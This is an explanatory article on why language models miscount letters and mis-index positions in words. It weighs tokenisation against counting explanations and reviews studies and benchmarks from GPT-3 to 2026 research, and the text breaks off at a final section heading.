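# Letter-counting and "nth letter" tasks as tests of how language models process text below the token

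## What letter and word-position tasks ask, and how a model reads text

A large language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly producing a likely next piece. Systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions this way. Letter-counting and "nth letter" tasks are short questions about the form of a text, not its meaning, such as how many r's are in "strawberry", what the word's seventh letter is, or which word is second from the end of a sentence. A child who can read can answer all three by pointing and counting. Models that wrote fluent essays got such questions wrong for years, and researchers still argue over why.

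There are two main explanations for why models make mistakes on these tasks. One is that text reaches a model in chunks of several letters, so the input doesn't contain the individual letters. The other is that models have trouble counting and tracking positions, which could cause mistakes even if they had every letter.

### From letters to tokens

A language model computes with numbers, so a separate program called a tokeniser first converts text into numbers. It cuts the text into units called tokens, which come from a fixed list, and replaces each token with its number on that list. The list can't include every word because new words keep appearing, as Barolo (2026) explains in *From Tokens To Agents*. Giving each letter a number instead would solve that problem but make every text several times longer to process. As a compromise, tokenisers give common words their own entries and split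 rare words into pieces.

Most current models use a token list built with byte-pair encoding. The method began in 1994 as a way of compressing data, and *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted it to splitting words. It starts with a list of single characters and splits every word of a training text into those characters. It then counts each pair of neighbouring symbols, weighting every word by how often it occurs, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, adds that symbol to the list, and repeats. The number of merges is the only setting the designer has to choose, and the length of the finished list is that number plus the length of the original character list.

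Take a tiny text that contains "berry" five times, "bell" four times, "ferry" twice and "cry" once. (The 2015 version also puts a marker at the end of each word, which this example leaves out.)

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | "berry" is now | "ferry" is now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b + e | 9 | be, r, r, y | f, e, r, r, y |
| 2 | r + y | 8 | be, r, ry | f, e, r, ry |
| 3 | r + ry | 7 | be, rry | f, e, rry |
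| 4 | be + rry | 5 | berry | f, e, rry |

The merges depend only on frequency, so syllables, word roots and spelling patterns matter only when they happen to be frequent. After four merges, "berry" is a single symbol, while "ferry", which differs by one letter, is still three.

Real vocabularies contain between 50,000 and 200,000 tokens, according to Barolo, and most entries are whole words. Each token's number is an arbitrary label. The model uses it to look up a long list of numbers for that token, learned in training, and passes the list through many layers of computation. Each layer revises the list based on the other tokens in the text. The list at a given layer is called the token's hidden state, and later arguments about what a model "knows" about spelling depend on what these hidden states contain.

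### What reaches the model when the word is "strawberry"

GPT-4's tokeniser splits "strawberry" into str | aw | berry, which contain one, zero and two r's, for a total of three. The model receives these pieces as the numbers 496, 675 and 15717, which *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (2024), on Legoktm's blog, reports from OpenAI's own display tool. Because the number 496 doesn't show which letters its token contains, the model must have learned in training that the token has one r if it is to use that fact.

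The split also changes with the word's capitals and the character in front of it. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, ran 16 such variants of "strawberry" through GPT-4's tokeniser and got 22 distinct tokens. The bare word splits into three pieces, but inside a sentence it normally follows a space, and the space and the word form one token. In capitals after a single quotation mark, it splits into five pieces: 'S | TR | AW | B | ERRY. The tokeniser's list holds 11 separate entries for "apple" alone, and the model has to learn the spelling of each.

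Other models split text differently. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* lists the tokeniser cl100k_base for GPT-4 and a newer one, o200k_base, for GPT-4o. According to *LLMs can't see pixels or characters*, a post on the forum LessWrong, o200k_base turns a plain question about the R's in "strawberry" into eight tokens, and the word "strawberry" with its leading space is a single token, number 101830.

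A model can still learn how its tokens are spelled. *CUTE* (2024), a benchmark of spelling and letter manipulation, says that models lack direct access to the characters in their tokens and can only infer them from context during training. Training text offers plenty of clues, and commenters under the LessWrong post mention typing errors, words rewritten in capitals, and program code that splits strings. One of them compares the model to a person who hears the word "strawberry" and can count the r's because they know how to spell it. Experiments are needed to show whether models know their tokens' spelling that well and can use it while doing something else.

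### The questions themselves

Seven kinds of question cover most of the research.

| Task | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | Spell "strawberry" letter by letter. | s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y |
| Letter counting | How many r's are in "strawberry"? | 3 |
| Nth letter | What is the seventh letter of "strawberry"? | e |
| First and last letter | What are the first letter of "apples" and the last letter of "piano"? | a and o |
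| Word length | How many letters are in "strawberry"? | 10 |
| Nth word | What is the third word of "The door was pushed open"? | was |
| Nth from the end | What is the fourth letter from the end of "strawberry"? | e |

Letter-counting and word-length questions are counting tasks, in which the model must say how many times something occurs. Questions about positions are indexing tasks, in which it must say what is at a given position or where a given item appears. *CharBench* (2025) scores the two families separately. Researchers also use variations, such as counting distinct letters (eight in "strawberry", since the three r's count once) in *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) and spelling words backwards in the work of Rabe and colleagues.

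Indexing from the end can add a second task, finding the length. In a sequence of length L, the item in position k from the end is item L − k + 1 from the start. For the fourth letter from the end of "strawberry", that gives 10 − 4 + 1 = 7, the e again. A person can start at the other end of the word, but a model that tracks positions only from the start would also need the length, and could get that wrong.

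A common word is usually one token, so answering "what is the third word?" requires finding a position but hardly any knowledge of spelling. *CUTE* sets the same kind of task on both letters and words. If a model succeeds on the words but fails on the letters, it has understood the instruction, so the failure must come from what it knows about the letters.

### Answering at once and answering in steps

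A model writes one token at a time, computing each from the text so far, including what it has already written. Its score on any of these tasks therefore depends on how much it writes before giving its answer.

When a model answers directly, its first output is the answer, such as the digit 3 for the number of r's in a word. The steps a person would do on paper (recalling the spelling, finding the r's, adding them up) all have to happen inside the model's layers before that digit appears. With step-by-step reasoning, the model writes its working first. Tokenisers generally have a token for every single letter, so once the model has written the word out one letter per line, the question is about a row of tokens rather than the letters inside one.

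A commenter on the LessWrong post asked an older model, gpt-3.5-turbo, to spell "strawberry" one letter per line and keep a running count of the r's. It reached 3, but it put the note marking the first r beside the a.

Users originally had to prompt a model to write out its working. In *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations*, Johnson and Hyland-Wood (2024) describe chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user includes an example with the steps a person would take. Many newer models produce long working unasked, and some let the user switch it off. Researchers can then compare the same model with and without working. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) found 77 models that allowed this comparison.

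A third route is to have the model use code. A post on Legoktm's blog describes asking ChatGPT to write and run a short Python program, which counted three r's. This is a good way to get the answer, but it doesn't show how the model handles letters, so anyone measuring that has to prevent the model from running code.

### Why anyone tests models on questions this easy

Letter tasks are useful tests because they are easy. When a model fails a hard exam question, the cause might be missing knowledge, a long chain of inference or ambiguous wording. A letter question rules out most of these causes. People also answer such questions almost perfectly. Native speakers made almost no mistakes on 20 examples of each task in *Multi-LMentry* (Moroni, Aula-Blasco and colleagues, 2025), a set of elementary language tasks in nine languages. Three beginners learning Basque still scored 96% on a sample of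 the Basque version.

Each question also has one right answer, which a program can check. But models often put the answer in a sentence, so the program must first extract it. Moroni and colleagues wrote about ten text patterns per task to do this, then compared the automatic verdicts with those of human markers. The two agreed 90.8% of the time in English and 81.4% in Basque, where word endings vary more. A difference of a few points between two models on such a test may therefore come from the marking rather than the models.

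A few lines of code can turn a word list into thousands of questions that no model has seen in that exact form, whereas a model may have memorised the answers to a published exam. Rabe and colleagues generated 2,450 counting questions and 2,450 indexing questions from ordinary lists of words 4 to 10 letters long.

Finally, the researcher can set the difficulty by a known amount. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) rates each word on four numbers. For "unbelievable", which GPT-4o's tokeniser splits into un | bel | ievable, they come out as follows:

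- 12 letters
- 3 tokens
- 4 repeats, which is the 12 letters minus the 8 different ones
- 4 repeats spread across tokens: b, e and l each occur in more than one token, 7 times in all, and 7 − 3 = 4

Errors that rise with the token count suggest a problem with how the text is split, while errors that rise with the number of repeats suggest a problem with adding them up. Dai and Fan simplify the task further. They give their model a row of identical symbols and ask how many there are, so only the length changes from one question to the next. Counting the row requires no knowledge, the row has no meaning, and no single symbol in it records the total.

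### From scrambled words to "strawberry"

Tests of this kind go back at least to GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper introducing the model, includes five tasks in which GPT-3 had to recover a common English word from a distorted version. Each task had 10,000 items. The scores below are for the largest GPT-3 model, first with no worked examples in the prompt and then with up to 100.

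| Distortion | Example | No examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters inserted between letters | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n → succession | 8.3% | 67.2% |
| All but the first two and last two letters shuffled | opoepnnt → opponent | 8.9% | 39.7% |
| Letters rotated | lyinevitab → inevitably | 3.7% | 37.9% |
| All but the first and last letter shuffled | criroptuon → corruption | 2.3% | 15.1% |
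| Word reversed | stcejbo → objects | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The OpenAI researchers pointed to the tokeniser. A GPT-3 token covered about 0.7 of a word on average, so the model had to pull tokens apart to do any of these tasks. The easiest task by far is the one in which stray punctuation breaks the word into something close to single letters, which suggests that tokenisation contributes to the difficulty. But the five tasks differ in other ways too (a shuffled word requires a search through possible words, for instance), so comparing them cannot establish the cause.

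By late 2023, *Unnatural Error Correction* had shown that GPT-4 could restore whole sentences almost perfectly even when all the letters in every word were shuffled, which most people cannot do. The surrounding sentence helps a good deal, but a reversed word on its own has no such context.

Avia Efrat, Or Honovich and Omer Levy released LMentry in 2022 as a general test, with 25 tasks that a primary-school pupil should solve without error. Nine concern letters: name the first or last letter of a word, write a word that starts with, ends with, contains or avoids a given letter, say which of two words is longer or shorter, and say which comes first in the alphabet. Six more concern the position of words, such as naming the word right after "was" in a sentence. The rest cover topics such as categories, number size and rhyme. Despite LMentry's reputation as a letter test, none of its tasks require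 counting how often a letter appears in a word or naming a letter in the middle of a word, such as the seventh.

The LMentry score multiplies accuracy by robustness, which measures how steady accuracy stays when the tester swaps the order of the words in the question, picks different words, rephrases the question or moves to a related task, such as from "more letters" to "fewer letters". A model therefore scores lower if it does well on only some versions of a question. When LMentry appeared, the state-of-the-art models, GPT-3 and its instruction-following successor InstructGPT, both made substantial errors on it. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, later reached 88.3% accuracy in English with a robustness of 87.8%, for a score of 77.5%.

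In 2025 Moroni and colleagues rebuilt the test in nine languages, with nearly a million items that native speakers wrote from scratch instead of translating from English. Across 18 models, average accuracy was 59.9% in English, 23.0% in Basque and 20.7% in German. The German result is odd because German text is abundant, and phi-4, a Microsoft model, scored 67.7% in Spanish but only 29.2% in German. Moroni and colleagues attribute the low German scores to the language's grammar. The patterns used to mark answers are at least as likely a cause, since the team checked them against human markers only in English and Basque. All 18 models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and none used explicit reasoning, so the scores don't show how well today's strongest systems would do.

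On the English tasks, models were better at finding the first letter of a word than the last, and better at finding the word after a given word than the word before it. Finding the preceding word was the hardest of the 25 tasks. Writing a word that starts with a given letter was among the easiest, and writing one that ends with a given letter was among the hardest. This may be partly because a model writes from left to right and has to choose its word before it reaches the ending.

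Letter-counting errors became widely known in August 2024, when screenshots of ChatGPT miscounting the r's in "strawberry" as two spread across social media. In an exchange reproduced on Legoktm's blog, ChatGPT counted one r in "straw" and two in "berry", added them to get three, and still gave two as the count for "strawberry". By the end of the month, TechCrunch and Inc. had run articles, and Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024) had collected examples. One reader there reported correct counts for "raspberry" and "loganberry". The example spread further because OpenAI was known to be working on a project code-named Strawberry.

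The word has since become too well known to be a good test, because the question and its answer are all over the internet and so presumably in the training data of every newer model. Rabe and colleagues found in January 2026 that many models had improved on the original question, but that small variants of it still caused errors in recent ones.

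## The case that tokenisation causes the failures

OpenAI's researchers suspected the tokeniser in 2020, when GPT-3 could not reverse the letters in a word. The argument has since become more detailed. A token's number carries no spelling, so the model has to learn the letters from other text during training. Few texts show how a token is spelled, and predicting the next token seldom requires knowing, so the model learns spelling slowly and with gaps. When someone asks how many r's are in a word, the model can have the spelling wrong before it starts counting.

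Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, argue that a model as large as GPT-4 should have enough layers to count to ten internally. If it miscounts the letters in a ten-letter word, they consider the tokeniser a leading possible cause.

### Where a model gets its spelling

In *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering*, Liu, Garrette and colleagues (2022) traced some of the misspellings in generated images to the language models inside image generators, which they called "character-blind" because they take tokens as input. To measure the effect, they gave language models single words and asked them to repeat each word with spaces between the letters. They sorted the words by how common they are and tested the models on words that were not in the spelling exercises.

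| Google model | Reads | Parameters | Commonest 1% of words | Rarest 50% of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-XXL | tokens | 11 billion | 68% | 90% |
| ByT5-XXL | bytes | 13 billion | 100% | 100% |
| PaLM | tokens | 8 billion | 84% | 69% |
| PaLM | tokens | 62 billion | 99% | 97% |
| PaLM | tokens | 540 billion | 100% | 99% |

T5 and ByT5 had extra training on spelling, while PaLM was given only 20 examples in its prompt. T5 did worst on the most common words, which is the reverse of the usual pattern. This is because its tokeniser encodes 87% of those words as single tokens, so the model never receives their parts separately. The tokeniser splits rarer words into pieces that also appear in other words, so the model can learn how each piece is spelled. Compared with a version that trained only part of the model, the extra training raised T5's score by 25 points on rare words but only 2 points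 on common ones, because learning to spell one single-token word does not help the model spell another.

PaLM's results are harder for the tokenisation view to explain. Liu and colleagues called its near-perfect score in English the "spelling miracle", because PaLM was never explicitly given the spellings of its tokens. It did less well in other languages, scoring 63% in Thai. By 2022, a large enough model could spell almost any English word on request, yet two years later ChatGPT was still counting two r's in "strawberry". Missing knowledge of spelling can't fully explain an error on such a common word. Defenders of the view also have to argue that recalling a spelling while using it for another task is harder than writing it out.

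Models can also pick up clues to spelling from text that doesn't spell words out. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, trained a small model on web text, then trained a classifier to tell whether a token contains a given letter from the token's initial list of numbers. Guessing would score 50%, and the classifier scored 66.7%. When they replaced every letter in the training text at random, leaving no real words, the classifier still scored 58.2%.

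That remaining signal came from the tokeniser. Byte-pair encoding applies its merges in a fixed order, so if b and c merge early, a token ending in b will rarely directly precede one starting with c inside a word. A model that learns which tokens follow which therefore picks up faint evidence about their letters. Links between form and meaning also help. When Sato and Sasano replaced each word piece with its own random string, which kept the grammar but broke those links, the score fell to 53.8%.

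The classifier did much better on tokens of up to three letters (80.4%) than on tokens of seven or more (62.3%), so models do know something about letters. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) reports that some facts about a word's letters could be read from its own tokens in all 16 models examined. The case that tokenisation causes the failures requires only that this knowledge is patchy and worse for long tokens.

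### Learning the letters late

*The Strawberry Problem* (Cosma, Rușeți et al., 2025) gives the fullest account of why language models are slow to learn how their tokens are spelled. It treats spelling as commonsense knowledge, which text tends to leave out because it is obvious. Writers almost never mention which letters a word contains, since any reader can see them, just as they rarely mention that a sheep has four legs. Researchers call this gap reporting bias.

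They put this in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; C) = E[ log( p(x, c) / ( p(x) · p(c) ) ) ]

Here X is the text around a word, C is the word's spelling, and E is an average over a body of text. The value is zero when X and C are unrelated. Cosma and colleagues argue that it is close to zero in ordinary text, even though a word determines its own spelling.

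Read literally, the formula doesn't support that. If every word has one spelling and every spelling belongs to one word, the surrounding text gives as much information about the spelling as about the word, and language models work because it gives a lot of information about the word. The argument does hold if it is about the link between a token's number and its letters, which ordinary text lacks. A model could learn to predict the "strawberry" token perfectly in sentences about jam without learning that the word contains an r.

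Cosma and colleagues built an artificial language to see how quickly a model can learn the link between a token and its letters. Each word was a random string of letters with its own token, and single letters and digits had tokens too. Within each version of the language, all words had the same length, either four, six or eight letters. The vocabulary ranged from 256 to 32,768 words. Each sentence was 16 words picked at random, so grammar, meaning and word frequency played no part.

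They then trained small models, with 10 million parameters, on 19 tasks. Seven involve whole words, such as deleting a given word or reversing the word order. The other twelve nearly all involve the letters inside words, such as deleting every r, keeping only every third letter or writing each word backwards. Some tasks also require the model to recover the original sentence from a scrambled one. Since a damaged word is split into single-letter tokens, the model repeatedly sees which letters belong to which token, which happens much less in real text. Despite the paper's title, none of the tasks requires the model to give a count, though keeping every third letter does require it to track position.

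Accuracy on the letter tasks stayed near zero for a long stretch of training and then climbed steeply. The climb came later with larger vocabularies or longer words. Word tasks depended much less on vocabulary size. Cosma and colleagues also built a version with a small extra module of about a million parameters that reads the letters of each token and passes the result to the main model. The table gives the number of training steps before accuracy on the letter tasks began to climb steeply, for four-letter words.

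| Vocabulary | Main model | Tokens only | Letters also supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 10 million parameters | more than 750,000 | 77,000 |
| 8,192 | 45 million | 180,000 | 53,000 |
| 8,192 | 150 million | 81,000 | 20,000 |
| 16,384 | 10 million | more than 750,000 | 110,000 |
| 16,384 | 45 million | 260,000 | 53,000 |
| 16,384 | 150 million | 110,000 | 45,000 |

With the smaller vocabulary, the smallest model took about as long to learn with letters as a model 15 times its size took without them. Shrinking the extra module to an eighth of the main model's width hardly changed the learning curves, so most of the benefit seems to come from access to the letters rather than from the module's size.

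### Why the jump is sudden

Cosma and colleagues explain the sudden climb with percolation theory, which describes how networks become connected. In their network, every token and every letter is a dot, and a line joins a token to a letter once training data has shown that the token contains it. The first lines form small, separate clusters. As more lines appear, the clusters start to join, and past a certain threshold most of the dots quickly merge into one large cluster.

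They took the idea from Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), who trained a model in *A Percolation Model of Emergence* on an invented language whose lines pair things with their properties. If the training text includes walking men, stoic men and walking lawyers, men and lawyers share a cluster, and the model can accept a stoic lawyer even if it has never read about one. A telephone, which only rings, stays in a separate cluster. With 100 things and 10,000 properties, there are a million possible lines, but the large cluster starts to form after about a thousand, the square root of a million.

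The theory predicts that the take-off point for spelling grows with the square root of the vocabulary size. When Cosma and colleagues rescaled their learning curves to account for this and for word length, the take-off points for different vocabularies lined up. In the table above, doubling the vocabulary delayed the take-off by a factor of 1.44 for the middle-sized model and 1.36 for the largest, close to the predicted factor of about 1.41.

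The theory is better at predicting when the jump comes than at explaining it. The inference about the stoic lawyer follows from what men and lawyers have in common, but two random words that both contain an r needn't share any other letter, so it's unclear what a model gains when the clusters join. The scoring may produce some of the suddenness by itself. An answer counts only if it is entirely correct, and writing 16 four-letter words backwards means getting 64 letters right. A model that gets 95% of letters right would produce a perfect sentence about 4% of the time, and one that gets 99% right, about 53% of the time. Cosma and colleagues reply that Lubana and colleagues found smoother measures turning at the same points as exact scores.

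They also trained the 10-million-parameter models on Wikipedia sentences, split by the GPT-2 and Llama 2 tokenisers. The model that read only tokens never learned the letter tasks, while the one with the extra module improved a great deal. Much larger models, such as PaLM, can learn these tasks, so the Wikipedia result is best read as evidence of how much harder the problem becomes with real text. Vocabularies are also growing, and Google's Gemma 3 has 256,000 tokens.

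### Letters against words

Two earlier studies, both from 2024, tested commercial models directly. In May, Shin and Kaneko (2024), in *Large Language Models Lack Understanding of Character Composition of Words*, gave GPT-4, Claude, Gemini 1.5 and the small open model Mistral 7B six letter tasks and a matching whole-word version of each. GPT-4's scores were typical. A perfect score is 1, and people scored at least 0.97 on every task in the table.

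| Task | With letters | With words |
|---|---|---|
| Find the words (or sentences) that contain it | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Insert it at a given place | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Delete it | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Replace it with another | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| Reorder | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Count it | 0.59 | 0.98 |

The replacing and counting tasks are the best evidence for the tokenisation view. The models did both almost perfectly with words but very badly when the same instructions concerned letters. Tasks that name a position are less clear evidence, because the models also did badly on the word versions, where knowing letters hardly matters. Asked for the seventh word from the end of "The Great Pyramid of Giza is one of the Seven Wonders", none of the four models gave the correct answer, "Giza". Shin and Kaneko accept that token-level training may not explain such failures.

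Reordering is the exception. Models scored between 0.88 and 0.93 on it, and an answer counted if it used exactly the letters of the original word, whether or not the result was a real word. That seems to require knowing the letters. Shin and Kaneko suspect that the models had seen many anagrams online, and all four failed on "supercalifragilistic", but they didn't test the idea. They also didn't ask the models to spell the words, so a low score could mean that a model didn't know the letters or that it knew them and failed to use them.

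### Joined letters against separate ones

In October 2024 Zhang and colleagues changed how the text was split into tokens. They start from token awareness, their term for whether a model knows a given property of a token, such as how many r's it contains. Without it, even a model that counts perfectly gets the wrong answer.

The researchers couldn't change the tokenisers of commercial models, so they wrote the same random strings of a's and b's in several ways. When a string is written normally, the tokeniser groups its letters into tokens of two to four. Putting each letter in quotation marks and separating them with commas makes each letter its own token. The table shows how often GPT-4o mini counted the a's correctly, over 1,000 strings for each range of lengths.

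| Letters in string | Joined, direct answer | Joined, step-by-step | Separate, direct answer | Separate, step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 | 30.1% | 45.7% | 50.7% | 96.8% |
| 20–30 | 15.1% | 9.1% | 15.8% | 81.6% |
| 30–40 | 6.4% | 2.0% | 7.9% | 56.1% |

Separating the letters makes a model that writes out its working much more accurate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed a smaller gain, from 50.6% to 87.3% on the longest strings. On those strings, every error that GPT-4o mini made with joined letters was an undercount, as one would expect if it missed a's inside a token like "abaa". With separate letters its errors were smaller, mostly between one and three too few.

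The results for direct answers look quite different. Separating the letters helped with short strings, but on the longest ones GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose only from 6.4% to 7.9%. If hidden letters were the only obstacle, revealing them should have helped much more. Rare letters were also easier to count than common ones. In strings of 80 to 100 letters, with the working written out, the model counted z's correctly 61.6% of the time and e's 51.9%. Tokenisation can't explain that gap, because every letter was a separate token.

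The improvement with step-by-step reasoning has a second possible cause. Separating the letters shows the model what they are, but it also gives the model one token per item to work through. When the letters are joined, the model has to break up the string as it goes and can lose its place. Zhang and colleagues' experiment doesn't distinguish between these two effects.

### Characters and pixels

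Practitioners often say more bluntly that the model can't see the letters. Brendan Long's July 2025 LessWrong post, *LLMs can't see pixels or characters*, applies this argument to several seemingly unrelated weaknesses, including letter counting, older models' bad arithmetic and poor results on visual puzzles.

Arithmetic is the post's strongest example. GPT-3 had a single token for "2020" and split other numbers in unpredictable places, so it couldn't add column by column. Newer tokenisers split numbers into fixed-length groups, starting from the right, and newer models are much better at arithmetic, though they are also larger and better trained. Long also found that Claude failed a grid puzzle given as screenshots, then solved it when it was typed out with one token per cell.

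The comparison with pixels is weaker, as Long found while writing the post. Models cut pictures into patches, but the numbers that represent a patch have room for every pixel in it, so patches need not lose detail in the way that tokens hide letters. Long now suspects that training is the cause, because it rewards recognising what a picture shows more than noticing small differences. Cosma and colleagues similarly argue that models learn spelling late because ordinary text gives them little to learn it from.

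Most of the disagreement under the post was about whether models know the letters anyway. Old models such as gpt-3.5-turbo can count the r's once a user tells them to spell the word out. Without that instruction they answer straight away, because nothing in the question shows that it is hard. On this objection, the model lacks the habit of checking. Long conceded part of this and dropped an earlier claim that a model could only succeed by memorising that the token has three r's, but still holds that the model has to get the letters from memory because they aren't in the input.

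Long offered "riedenheit", a fragment of the German word "Zufriedenheit", as a test. It is a single token for GPT-4o, and ChatGPT misspelled it or mistook it for a different word. Gemini, whose tokeniser splits it into three tokens, spelled it correctly. But ChatGPT also spelled it correctly when someone rephrased the question. These results come from single prompts, so they are weak evidence either way.

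The two sides disagree most about common words. Any large model can spell "strawberry", so not knowing the letters doesn't explain the famous mistake in counting its r's. Long's side has to claim that recalling and counting the letters inside the model's layers, without writing anything down, is too much to do at once. The objectors can accept that and still say that the solution is to write the letters down. Misspelled words make a better test, because a memorised answer about the usual spelling will be wrong. In November 2025, Rabe and colleagues got Gemini to answer incorrectly by adding an extra r to "strawberry" and a distracting remark in brackets.

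### What should follow if tokenisation is the cause

This view can be tested because it predicts that errors follow token boundaries. Two words with the same number of letters and the same repeats should differ in difficulty if the tokeniser splits them differently, and a word should become easier or harder when a capital letter or a missing space changes its split. Long tokens should be harder than short ones, as results from Sato and Sasano's classifier and Cosma and colleagues' longer words both suggest. Splitting a word into more, shorter pieces could therefore help.

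Questions about whole words should cause little trouble. Shin and Kaneko's Giza question already counts against that.

If tokenisation causes the failures, they should also disappear when each letter arrives as a separate token, even when the model answers directly. Zhang and colleagues' results on their longest strings are some evidence against this, although those strings, at 30 to 40 letters, are much longer than ordinary words.

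Changing the tokeniser should help too. A byte-level model such as ByT5 should handle letters about as well as words, and so should a model that sees the same word split in many ways during training. *StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach. If a model that receives every letter separately still miscounts, the problem is in how it counts.

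## The case that counting, not spelling, causes the failures

When Nan Xu and Xuezhe Ma asked Meta's Llama 3 how many a's are in "confusable", it answered two. When they had it reason first, it wrote the word out as c-o-n-f-u-s-a-b-l-e and correctly counted one a. *LLM The Genius Paradox*, which prints both replies, contains many such cases, and they are the best argument for the counting view. The model could spell the word, but when it answered at once, it didn't go through the letters and keep a running total.

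Counting explains the famous "strawberry" mistake better than tokenisation does, since any large model can spell the word. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count*, similarly argues that a model has seen the word's tokens so often that they should be familiar however the tokeniser splits it. Familiarity doesn't guarantee spelling, though, since Google's T5 spelled the most common words worst. One of the article's own examples, in which Google's AI Overview kept finding P's in "Google", is also a spelling error rather than a counting error.

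### Testing the popular explanations

Xu and Ma picked 500 English words at random and asked GPT-4o and eight smaller open models four questions about them. The table gives the share of correct answers when the models could answer in any way.

| Question | GPT-4o | Eight open models |
|---|---|---|
| Letter occurrence | 82.4% | 27.2–60.8% |
| Substring (is "raw" part of "strawberry"?) | 87.4% | 50.3–73.0% |
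| Word length | 92.0% | 26.0–74.6% |
| Distinct letters | 89.2% | 4.4–70.2% |

Some open models scored no better than 50% on the substring questions, which is what guessing would score because half the answers were "yes". The counting view doesn't easily explain this, since the questions require no counting. Llama 3 answered that "Elvp" is part of "Elvis", which is a mistake about letters.

In the letter-occurrence test, the letter to be counted appeared at least once in every word and 1.22 times on average, so it appeared exactly once in at least 78% of the words. A program that always answered "one" would have beaten all eight open models and nearly matched GPT-4o. Llama 3 scored 34.6%, so on at least 43% of the questions the letter appeared once and the model still got the answer wrong. Bad addition can't explain those errors, because there was only one occurrence to count. A model that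 couldn't keep count and guessed a plausible number would make them.

Xu and Ma then tested the popular explanations one at a time. To test tokenisation, they altered the words so that the tokeniser broke them into smaller pieces, for example by swapping or shuffling letters or putting dashes, spaces or commas between them. They also bypassed the tokeniser and entered each word as single-letter tokens. No alteration helped every model, and the single-letter tokens produced similar or worse scores. They conclude that tokenisation doesn't cause the failures.

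The single-letter result is the stronger half of that evidence. Requiring one alteration to help every model is a strict test, and shuffling a word turns it into nonsense, which may make the question harder for other reasons. The result on altered words also seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that separating the letters helped GPT-4o mini answer directly on short strings. Both results may be right, since the models and materials differed.

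A second explanation is that the models lack letter-level text in training. To test it, Xu and Ma gave the models film reviews and tweets spelled out in single letters and asked what sentiment they expressed. Accuracy was only slightly lower than on normal text and stayed well above chance, so the researchers rejected this explanation too. But reading a spelled-out review requires getting from letters to words, while counting the r's in "strawberry" requires getting from a token to its letters. A model could be good at the first and bad at the second.

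### Why they recommend reasoning first

If the models already have the knowledge, the remedy is to get them to use it. Extra training on mathematics or code didn't help the open models answer the questions, but the code models solved them when the researchers asked for a Python program. The code models could write a correct counting procedure but didn't follow it when answering in ordinary language.

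Training on the task itself had narrow effects. After 10,000 practice questions on letter occurrence, Llama 3's score on those questions rose from 34.6% to 70.4%, but its score on distinct letters fell from 57.8% to 35.0%. If the practice had improved the model's spelling or its general ability to count, its scores on the other tasks should have risen too, so it probably learned a routine for one kind of question.

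Having models reason before answering worked far better. Xu and Ma tried several methods, including asking for the steps before the answer and taking a majority vote over five sampled lines of reasoning. All of them beat direct answers on all four tasks, and GPT-4o came close to 100%. Xu and Ma therefore recommend that developers teach models to reason before responding during initial training. Many later models do this by default.

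The gain alone doesn't show that counting was the problem, since writing a word out also separates its letters. But single-letter tokens alone didn't help, while written working helped a great deal, and together these results favour the counting view.

Llama 3's score on the distinct-letters question ranged from 21.6% to 82.6% across six phrasings of the same request. Xu and Ma rule out phrasing as the cause of the failures because no version helped consistently. Still, with a 61-point range, a single score is weak evidence of what a model of this kind has learned, and small differences between conditions deserve little weight.

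### Repeated letters

Another 2024 study, the one that rated "unbelievable" by its letters, tokens and repeats, tested eight models, including versions of GPT-4o and Llama, on 10,000 words. It found that the frequency of a word or its tokens had no significant effect on errors. If spelling were the obstacle, one would expect more errors on rare words and rare tokens, whose letters a model has had less chance to learn.

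Errors rose with the number of letters and tokens in a word, and most strongly with the number of repeated letters. Most of the models couldn't count correctly in words where a letter appeared more than twice. They seldom reported letters that weren't in the word, so the researchers concluded that models recognise letters but fail to count them. Long words tend to have both more tokens and more repeated letters, so these correlations are hard to separate.

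A more direct comparison used letters that appear twice in a word, either in the same token, like the r's in "berry", or in two different tokens. If models didn't know that "berry" has two r's, they should make more errors when both copies are in one token. The error rates were about the same. Since the models did well with letters that occur once in a token, the researchers inferred that the errors with two tokens came from adding up the counts.

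They also suggested, more simply, that models may favour the answers they have seen most often. A given letter usually appears in a word once or not at all, so this habit would explain why most errors were too low when the true count was two or three. But most errors were too high when the true count was one, so a pull towards small numbers can't fully explain the failures.

Some models' answers barely depend on the question. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) tested models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 letter-counting questions, with the correct answers split equally among one, two and three. The models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Gemma and Qwen models nearly always gave the same answer, usually "1", while Llama models spread their answers almost evenly across the three. This pattern is evidence that the outputs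 don't reflect a count, though the models may have computed one internally.

Models also made more errors on common letters than on rare ones, perhaps because a common letter such as e is more likely to occur twice in a word. But Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap between z's and e's in random strings that contained both about equally often, so repeats can't explain that gap. *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025) suggests that common letters have more linguistic associations, which interfere with the count, but doesn't test the idea.

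### Why counting is hard for a transformer

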